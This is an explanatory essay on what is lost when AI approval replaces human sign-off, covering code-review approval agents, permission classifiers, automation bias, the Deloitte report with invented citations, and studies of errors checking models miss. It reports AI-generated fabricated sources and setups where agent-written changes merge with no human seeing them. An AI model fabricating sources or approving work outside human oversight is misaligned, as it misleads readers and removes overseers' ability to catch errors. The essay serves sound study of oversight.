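# What is lost when AI approval replaces human sign-off in business workflows

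## What a sign-off does and how a model takes it over

A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person that a piece of work may go ahead. Companies ask for one before they publish an advertisement, change a price, release software or close a compliance alert. Usually a maker produces the work and a separate checker decides whether it passes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce much of this work, and during 2026 several software vendors began to offer models that check it too. In AI approval, a model decides that the work may go ahead, and no person approves that item.

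Suppose a company wants to raise a subscription price on its website from $29 to $32 a month. A marketing writer edits the page and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the site's code that must pass checks before it is merged into the live version. Automated tests confirm that the page still loads. A product manager compares the new price with the price list and remembers that the sales team promised German customers the old price until January. She asks for a footnote, the writer adds it, and she clicks "approve". The system records her name and the time, and the page goes live that afternoon.

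Under AI approval, the writer, or a model acting on the writer's request, opens the same pull request. A checking model reads the edit, the rest of the page and a price file stored with the site's code, and finds that the figures agree. The company's policy file classifies changes to page text as low-risk. The model posts an approval, and the new price is live within half an hour. Nobody wrote the German promise down where the model could read it, so the page has no footnote.

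*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real change that took a similar route at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After a customer misread a page of technical documentation, a product manager asked whether a fix was under way, and a Claude agent opened a pull request. A reviewing model found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, an approval agent passed it, and it merged the same evening.

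### The jobs inside a sign-off

The product manager's sign-off served five purposes. She checked the draft for errors, added a fact it lacked, and accepted responsibility for the page. She also learned about the price change, so she could explain it if the writer left. The writer probably took more care, knowing that she would look.

Researchers know most about code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it merges, because software teams leave a written record of it. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was a main reason people gave for reviewing, but most of the comments dealt with style, small improvements and questions about the author's intent. Google's study *Modern Code Review* drew on 12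 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Reid, in *Modern code review*, a summary of the Google study, ranks several purposes above finding bugs, including keeping the code consistent, making sure more than one person knows each part of it, and preventing accidents. On that reading, a trial that counts only the bugs an AI approver misses leaves out most of the purposes of review.

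The missing footnote falls under the job of adding knowledge. A developer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers handle AI-written pull requests, said that "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does." The developer was talking about models that write code, but a model that checks code starts with the same gap. That gap matters more as makers get faster. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those asked to compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Companies can close part of the gap by writing more down. In Anthropic's guide for engineering teams, *AI in the PR review loop*,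 the technical lead tells the checking model to look for bugs and to compare each change with the written specification and the implementation plan.

There is less evidence on how carefully the maker works. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability to colleagues as something like a social contract. When a model reviewed their work, they felt accountable only to their own professional standards. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of published research, lists this loss of accountability as a risk and attributes it to the absence of social validation. These are engineers' accounts of their own motives, and they don't measure how many more errors makers let through when no colleague reviews their work.

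Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes the opposite view and argues that agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps unaided) can serve every stated goal of review more cheaply than people can. Monperrus counts four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. To transfer knowledge, agents would write explanations and update the documentation when code is merged. Monperrus concedes that colleagues would have fewer informal conversations and that companies would need mentoring or pair programming to replace them. Responsibility is not one of the four goals, but Monperrus makes an exception for regulated code in which a named person must bear legal accountability, and keeps human approval there. The paper synthesises earlier work and reports no new experiment. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in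 *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a causal theory of review from practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads. In their account, whether AI helps or harms the software depends on the expertise people bring and on how the team structures its reviews.

### The parts of an AI approver

A checking model is a language model with material to read, written instructions, some tools and permission to post a result. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which several agents read a code change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then tests every suspected problem against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The product labels the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Anthropic says the average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

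The written instructions consist of a rubric, which sets what the model looks for, and an approval policy, which sets what may pass. Anthropic's product takes its rubric from a file called REVIEW.md, where a team can define what counts as an important finding, cap the number of trivial comments or exempt whole folders. *PR Routing & Approval*, from the AI coding tool company Cursor, describes a system that looks for a policy file in the folder of each changed file and in every folder above it, and gives the closest one priority. If a pull request edits the policy itself, Cursor applies the old version so that a maker can't loosen the rule in the same change that needs approval.

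A threshold between the rubric and the policy sets how confident the model must be before it raises a finding. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of real errors that it lets through. Suppose 20 of 200 changes contain an error, and the model flags 25 changes, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its miss rate is 25%. If a higher threshold reduces the flags to 10, 9 of them correct, precision rises to 90% and the developers stop complaining about false alarms, but the miss rate rises to 55%.

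In the same example, the model leaves 175 changes unflagged at the lower threshold, and 170 of them (97%) are sound. But "97% of the changes it approved were fine" is weak evidence that the model checks well, because a checker that approved all 200 changes without reading them would score 90%.

A reporting threshold that works when a model advises a human reviewer can be wrong when the model approves changes itself. Anthropic suggests that for less important folders a team might tell the model to report only findings that are "near-certain and severe". If a person still reads every change, this setting saves time, and the reader may catch what the model left out. If a change is approved whenever the model reports nothing, every error below the threshold gets through unless another check stops it.

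The last part is the rule that turns findings into a decision to pass, block or escalate to a person. Anthropic's reviewer always ends with a neutral result that blocks nothing, but a team can write a script that stops the merge if the review reports any important findings. A review that crashes or runs out of time also ends neutral, so the script has to stop the merge when the count of findings is missing. CodeAnt, another vendor, builds more of the decision rule into its product. Its agent approves a change only if the model reports no blockers, rates the risk within the permitted level and gives at least 80% confidence, and if no policy rule calls for a person. Changes of more than 300 files, or more than 60,000 characters of edits, go to a human because the model cannot evaluate them whole. Cursor's agent waits about eight minutes for other AI reviewers to finish and withholds approval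 if they have not. But if one of those reviewers never started on the latest version, the agent decides without it. Two products described as waiting for a security review can therefore behave differently when that review fails to run.

OpenAI has applied this design to actions. Its coding agent, Codex, normally pauses for a person's approval before it does something risky, such as reaching a blocked website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a second model approves or refuses the request instead. After a refusal, the agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no new permissions, but a person no longer reviews each request.

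### Three arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the model advises and a person approves, so the sign-off survives, at least on paper. When Anthropic introduced its reviewer in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By November it was also offering an approval agent as part of its Claude Ship suite. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) distinguishes advice from approval. Copilot states in every review whether a change looks ready, but that statement has no effect on whether the change can be merged. If an administrator turns on a further setting, which is off by default, Copilot's approval counts towards the number the project requires.

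A second arrangement sorts work into risk tiers by the harm it could do and lets the model approve the low tiers. *Auto-approval*, by the vendor cubic, suggests letting the model approve documentation, changes to tests and small configuration edits, and leaving product logic, infrastructure, security and data models to people. Somebody approves the low-tier class once, in advance, and nobody signs off on the individual items, so the safeguard depends on how the work is sorted. The $32 price counts as a small edit to page text if work is sorted by file type, but it belongs with billing if work is sorted by possible harm.

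In the third arrangement, the model approves everything except named exceptions, so human sign-off is no longer the norm. Monperrus recommends it, with high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code as the exceptions. The software company StrongDM goes further and tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", in an instruction quoted by Newman and colleagues. Under tiering, a company lists what the model may approve, so a kind of change that nobody foresaw goes to a person. Under the third arrangement, the model approves that change because it isn't on the list of exceptions.

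A company can also shift from one arrangement to another through its settings. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for its approval agent, lists several ways a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without any human seeing it. Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not by itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

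### How common this is

The most recent figures come from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported them in November. Of the 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 finished the survey. It found that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but this finding calls for some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

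Forty-seven percent of survey respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, so for most of these companies the model's review is advice rather than approval. Data from public GitHub projects are consistent with this. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human-written ones. Those data predate the approval features that GitHub and Anthropic released in the autumn.

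The survey is less clear about how much the remaining human check is worth. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look, a judgement that risk tiers depend on. Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. This improves precision but does not reduce the miss rate, because nobody verifies what the model did not flag. When asked who answers for a change that one agent wrote, another reviewed and an automated system merged, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% the person who approved it. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped errors, which pass every check and reach production. The rest would have little evidence of whether AI approval had made their releases worse.

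## How good was the human check?

When a model takes over a reviewer's approvals, the additional errors that get through are the ones the reviewer would have caught and the model misses. To count them, a company must know what share of errors the reviewer was catching. Approval logs don't show this, because they list the work the reviewer stopped but don't distinguish errors the reviewer missed from sound work.

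A second reading of approved work can help estimate how many errors the first reviewer missed. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 web pages, stops 40 that contain real errors and approves the other 960. The company picks 120 of the approved pages at random, one in eight, and gives them to a specialist with plenty of time, who finds errors on five. That suggests about 40 faulty pages among the 960, so the editor caught 40 of roughly 80, a recall of 50%. This recall estimate is rough because it rests on five pages, and it is probably too high because the specialist will miss some errors too.

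The company can't tell from recall alone what it would lose. A model that also catches half of the errors might catch the same 40 as the editor, or the 40 that the editor missed. To find out, the company has to run both checkers on the same pages and record whether the editor, the model, both or neither caught each known error.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes such a comparison. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks actions instead. It is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems.

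Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval had no consequences. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

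Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the model allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that replaced these people with this model would lose 6 catches and gain 800. If it kept the people to check what the model let through, they would catch 6 of the model's 116 misses, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, people would have caught about 16 of those misses, so the commands that got past the model were probably harder for people too. With only six catches, though, the true rate at which people catch the model's misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The table also gives every command the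 same weight, although one could matter more than hundreds of others. Anthropic does not describe the six commands that only people caught, and a company that ran this test on its own work would want to read each command in that group.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier called this "approval fatigue". Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The drop still complicates the idea of having people review commands after the model. The testers saw every prompt, whereas a person who received only the model's doubtful cases would see far fewer and might examine each more carefully.

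The comparison covers only recall, so a model that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. The post reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one refusal, but not how many of those refusals were right.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of prompts if three in a thousand were dangerous. The comparison with plans is more informative. Claude can present a plan for approval before a large task, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, are written in ordinary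 language, and let users judge whether the work is what they want. The 39% doesn't measure how well users detect bad plans, though, because they may reject a sound plan after changing their minds.

Many users had already weakened the check themselves. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Managers who believe that a person currently reviews each action may be wrong, and they can check the settings to find out.

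Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7 for severity. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

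These figures are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose the pipeline flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, 6 of them harmful, and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, 7 of them harmful. Auto mode looks much better among flagged sessions (2.3% against 6%), even though it had slightly more harmful sessions overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and done different work. A model graded the sessions, and its mistakes affect both figures.

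The experiment avoids those problems but has others. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database. The planted commands were all of the kind that the classifier is meant to stop, and none resembled a wrong price or an unsupported claim in an advertisement. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the experiment's results to explain why auto mode would become the default. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but a company should not assume that either rate applies to its own approvals.

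Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice assumes reviewers pay more attention when they know the stakes are high. The rejected plans make this plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### From a click to a sign-off

A permission prompt is a weak form of sign-off. It interrupts a task that the person wants to finish, it shows a line of technical text, and a developer may face hundreds in a day. The product manager who approved the $32 price looked at one page, knew what the sales team had promised, and expected to hear about any mistake. We can't tell from a test of permission prompts how many wrong prices she would have caught. The results apply better to an analyst who closes 200 compliance alerts in a morning, or a brand manager who clears banner advertisements in batches.

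When a model reads the work first, the person reviewing it is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that audit software for security flaws, summarises the research on people and distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Omission is the greater danger for a reviewer who approves a pull request after seeing that the model raised no problems.

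Researchers can measure errors of commission fairly cleanly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a method in which a person judges a case alone before seeing the system's advice. Each correct first judgement that the person abandons for wrong advice counts as automation bias, which separates it from ordinary mistakes. Most research has linked the bias to multitasking, but it also appears when people have only one task, so giving reviewers fewer competing tasks won't necessarily remove it. People are also more likely to follow a system's advice when they trust the system more than themselves, which is a reason to worry about junior reviewers.

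The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work and when they had a favourable view of AI. Most approval screens also make objecting more work than approving, since approval takes one click and an objection requires a written explanation.

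According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a system when they must decide before they see its recommendation. Companies could therefore have reviewers record a verdict before the model's findings appear. Reviewers would then have to read the work properly, which takes the time that the company hoped to save. Explanations from the model can make over-reliance worse, but they help when they make its answer easy to verify.

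A careless approval can also weaken the checks that follow it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents prepare each stage of a review and people verify their output. In its example, an agent links a small visual change to the wrong task description. If the author of the change accepts the link unread, later agents summarise the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. Even a diligent reviewer would then have little chance of seeing the problem.

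Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) applies this research to the law. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Training does not eliminate automation bias, and reviewers end up approving work without examining it. Requiring human oversight then creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies blame the reviewer for a faulty system. Spatola raises a similar objection to recent American rules in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

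Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. This is not an argument for AI approval. Green was writing about government decisions, before companies had language models that could approve work, but the demand for evidence applies equally to companies that want to keep their human check and those that want to drop it.

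### Human code review and the case against it

Code review should show the human check at its best, because the reviewers are professionals who work on their own product under their own names. In *Party of One for Code Review*, Beck, who has long written about how programmers work, says the ideal was rigorous inspection but the reality was "hey, can you look at this before I merge it?"

Research on what reviewers catch is thinner than either side's confidence suggests. Czerwonka and colleagues, writing about Microsoft in 2015, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", which Monperrus takes to mean deep errors of logic. McIntosh and colleagues found that projects with more of their code reviewed tended to have fewer defects after release. Monperrus points out in a longer draft of the paper that disciplined teams may simply have both more review and fewer defects.

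Bacchelli and Bird's tally of review comments at Microsoft shows what reviewers comment on, not what share of the bugs they find. A reviewer who leaves fifty comments on style and points out two bugs has found every bug if the change contained only two. Calculating that share, called recall, requires knowing how many bugs there were.

Monperrus makes two arguments against mandatory human review. First, an agent can write hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error inside them, and a reviewer who sees tidy code and passing tests has little reason to do the exhausting work of tracing it. The review becomes a formality that gives the company only "the appearance of assurance". Second, developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Agents multiply the changes but not the reviewers, so the queue grows and people hurry. Monperrus proposes that an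 independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is unsure.

The argument about volume is hard to dispute, and the LeadDev survey supports it. The argument about attention has weaker support. Monperrus backs the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agent-written code with the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents. In a more recent study of public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merged several times faster than human-written ones and drew less discussion. Rubber-stamping would produce that pattern, but so would a larger share of simple changes among the agent-written pull requests.

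A poor human check does not establish that the model's check is good. Monperrus relies partly on a benchmark in which agents repair more than 80% of the software problems they receive, but someone has already noticed and described those problems. In the longer draft, Monperrus calls for a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers on changes with known defects, and concedes that until one exists, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". The proposal also needs agents that recognise when they are unsure. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change where a doubtful human would speak up, and suggests requiring several agents to agree, but the same draft lists whether models of the same family share blind spots as an open research question.

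Some replies accept much of this. Crosley, who runs a pipeline of agents like the one Monperrus recommends, agrees in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that the compulsory approval checkbox is finished. In Crosley's experience, the human work moved from inspecting code to owning the intent the code was supposed to satisfy. That intent resembles the plans that Claude Code's users rejected so often. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same progress, arguing that because agents write so well, deciding whether to trust their code is now the hard part of engineering, and review is the most valuable skill. Osmani adds that a solo developer without users and a team with a ten-year-old application face different problems.

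A more direct objection is that the agents weren't ready. A post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog contrasts Monperrus's argument with results from c-CRAB, a National University of Singapore benchmark that appeared in the same month. The review agents tested on c-CRAB together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. That figure describes the agents of mid-2026 and comes without a human score for comparison.

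The disagreement is partly about which human check a model has to beat. A mediocre model may catch more than a reviewer who approves 60 changes a day after a glance. But the company could instead send that reviewer the six riskiest changes each day and let the model handle the rest. For those six, the fair comparison is with a rested person who has time to read. Neither Anthropic's testers nor Monperrus's overloaded reviewers show what such a person would catch.

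### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Hollow sign-off also happens outside software. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that was outside her field and that Rudge had never heard of, and the book did not exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the price in US dollars), says the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

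Deloitte (2025) explained what had happened in a letter to the Department of Finance. The client had agreed that AI could be used to analyse the system's code. Near the end of the project, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, tasks that must have seemed clerical. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the source material. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but did not find them all.

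Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive gave a less favourable account in a letter of apology to the department, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The two letters leave it unclear whether someone checked the citations against their sources and missed the false ones, or nobody checked them. A company would address the first failure with better checking tools and the second by requiring fewer approvals or enforcing them more carefully, but it can't determine which occurred from a sign-off that records only a name and a date.

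The human sign-off still left somebody answerable, which is one of its purposes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, in a letter included in its *Documents released under FOI* (2025), and CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte paid. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, the Australian Financial Review reported in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

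We can't tell from one failure that reached the newspapers how often Deloitte's reviewers catch such errors, and the firm has not said how many they corrected in this report. Some of the errors were easier to catch than others. A search of a library catalogue would probably have exposed the invented books, and a model with access to the catalogue could have run it. Another citation gave a false title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. The journalist who questioned the department doubted that the article supported Deloitte's point, and a checker would have had to read it to find out.

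## Which errors a checking model leaves unflagged

Some errors, such as those in the citations in Deloitte's report, are harder to catch than others, but a single recall figure doesn't show how much harder. A model that catches 80% of errors may miss a few of every type or nearly all of one type, and a company that uses it for approvals needs to know which.

Researchers usually study which errors a checking model misses by planting known errors in sound documents and counting how many the model reports. This method has produced detection rates for false statements and omissions. Measurements are partial for missing background facts, suppressed findings and work that games its test. The claim that models fail to flag a brief that is itself wrong, or harm that builds up across many items, rests mainly on argument.

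### Facts missing from what the model reads

A model can compare a piece of work only with what it learned in training, what someone gives it and what it can look up. The promise to German customers was in none of these places. Other facts are missing because they are too recent. For example, a hotel chain closes a rooftop pool on Monday after an accident. On Tuesday, the model approves a draft email about the pool after comparing it with last month's description of the hotel. The chain discovers the mistake when guests complain, or when an employee who knew about the accident opens the email.

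Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review each one in a fresh session. The model caught 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the internal contradictions, but only 13% of the contextual errors, which make the work unsuitable for its intended setting. The ranking of these error types deserves more weight than the exact percentages, because the study is small and by one person, its records don't include the model's raw output, and Song discarded one batch of reviews from another part of the experiment because its origin was uncertain.

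Giving a checking model more to read helps it catch errors when the facts it needs are written down. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a reviewing model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code. When given only the edited lines, it often lacked the context it needed.

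Catching an error that depends on an unwritten fact requires a person who knows that fact. A company can rely less on that person by keeping a short list of current exceptions, such as closed facilities, promises to particular customers and open legal disputes, for the model to read with every item. Someone has to be responsible for the list, and it will always be slightly out of date.

### Plausible false statements

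A brochure for a water filter claims that a laboratory found it removes 99% of lead, but the figure in the laboratory's report is 90%. A model that reads only the brochure can only judge whether 99% sounds likely. It does, so the model has no reason to flag it. The error surfaces when a competitor or a regulator asks for the report.

To test AI reviewers, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Some were numerical or mathematical mistakes, which a reader can often catch from the paper alone. Others misrepresented the findings of a cited paper, which a reader would need to know or open to catch the error. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that several systems caught. Its last column also includes general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

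| Reviewer | Misrepresented citations | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors | All planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Claude Code, with detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 70.6 |

The first three systems received the same one-sentence request for a referee report, yet their totals differ by almost 50 percentage points. A company can therefore learn little from a published rate for "AI review" about the model it is about to buy. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, has to fetch and read the cited papers. It caught about twice as many misrepresented citations as GPT-5.5 but still missed more than half.

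Retrieval made no clear difference on a matching set of machine-learning papers, where the best systems that didn't have to retrieve anything caught 58 to 60% of the bad citations and Skepthical caught 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' training had covered that literature better than astrophysics. Training doesn't cover a company's laboratory reports, supplier contracts or price lists, so the astrophysics results are the better guide for business use, though they may be optimistic.

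The remedy is to require a source for each claim and make the model open it. For arithmetic, running code is a better check than reading. Claude Code did best on numerical errors because it wrote and ran short programs. Instructions also matter, at least for weaker models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older open models reviewed conference papers containing 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims against its results. With the ordinary request, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed the direction of an effect.

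Models do seem to catch more than people when the evidence is in front of them and the work is tedious. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents and compared several models with human reviewers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the higher recall for all three classes of error:

| Planted error | GPT-4o recall | Human recall | GPT-4o precision | Human precision |
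|---|---|---|---|---|
| General slips, such as impossible dates | 79% | 61% | 39% | 83% |
| Misused financial terms and rules | 52% | 45% | 43% | 85% |
| Faulty reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57% | 44% | 28% | 85% |

Most of GPT-4o's flags were wrong, while most of the people's were right. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to generate the errors. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which the model caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. A company can hand over routine comparison with more confidence than any other part of a sign-off. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes model checks of about 7,000 fields in 200 real applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human intervention.

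### Omissions

A model that checks each sentence against its source can miss an omission, because there is no sentence to check. For example, a bank's loan page might contain only true sentences but leave out the fee for early repayment. The bank might learn of the omission only two years later, when a customer pays off a loan and disputes the charge.

A technical explanation for why language models miss omissions is that they work by attention, a mechanism that weights each piece of text by its relevance, and a gap contains no text to weight. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested models outside medicine with an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models found insertions easily, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find deletions.

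Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the harder case, in which there is no original to compare. They made flawed copies of sound notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. A checking model read the consultation transcript with either the sound note or the flawed one, and the researchers recorded whether it rated the flawed note worse. With ties counted as half, eight versions of the checker scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered facts and between 50% and 63% on omissions, where guessing would score 50% on either.

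A company would have only one note to check, so it needs the model to flag a bad note without a good one for comparison. Of the versions of the checker that gave a numerical score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound notes, a difference small enough to be noise.

Telling the model to look for omissions helped somewhat. One checker already in commercial use was instructed that omissions were not errors, and it flagged 16% of the notes with omissions. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Explicitly telling the checker to report omissions raised the rate to 26%, but it also flagged 12% of the sound notes.

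Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts established in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. With a single long prompt and time to reason, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound ones. A version that split the work into separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Even the version that caught more missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission, and both failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

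The results may overstate the problem for two reasons. The eight basic checkers ran without extended reasoning, to keep costs at a level Fox and colleagues considered realistic. When they repeated one design with a Gemini model, the model caught about 20% of omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of the sound notes. The lead author also works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

But the same asymmetry appears in a quite different task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of acceptable answers to questions about word meanings, some with wrong answers added and some with right ones removed. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong answers but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model recovered 37.5% of the missing answers, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that had nothing wrong with it.

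People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a company that replaces a human reviewer with AI could plausibly catch more false statements and fewer omissions than before. It might catch more errors in total even as its loan pages got worse.

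The bank's lawyers can write a single list of the fees, rates and cancellation rights that the loan page must include, and a model or a simple program can check for each. A report or a meeting summary has no standard list, so the model must make a new one from the source material each time and will leave some things out.

### Faithful execution of a wrong brief

A sales director wants to offer 20% off to customers on annual plans, but the written brief says "existing customers". The maker prepares an email to all existing customers. The checker confirms that the audience, discount and dates match the brief, and the email goes out. Finance notices the mistake at the end of the month, after thousands of customers on monthly plans have used the code.

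Checking the work more closely against the brief doesn't help when the brief itself is wrong. The director's colleague might have asked whether she really meant everyone. A model could ask too, but a rubric for verifying compliance with the brief gives it no reason to. Trębacz and colleagues want a deployed code reviewer to avoid presuming too much about what the developer intended. That is sensible for a tool that comments on other people's work, but it also makes the tool less likely to ask about an odd request.

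No study here measures how often models approve work that faithfully follows a mistaken request. The closest evidence comes from another part of Song's experiment, in which some reviewers saw the original request along with the finished work. They caught 22% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for reviewers who saw only the work. The difference in overall scores could be due to chance, but seeing the request clearly didn't help much. Song planted errors only in the work, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice a mistaken request.

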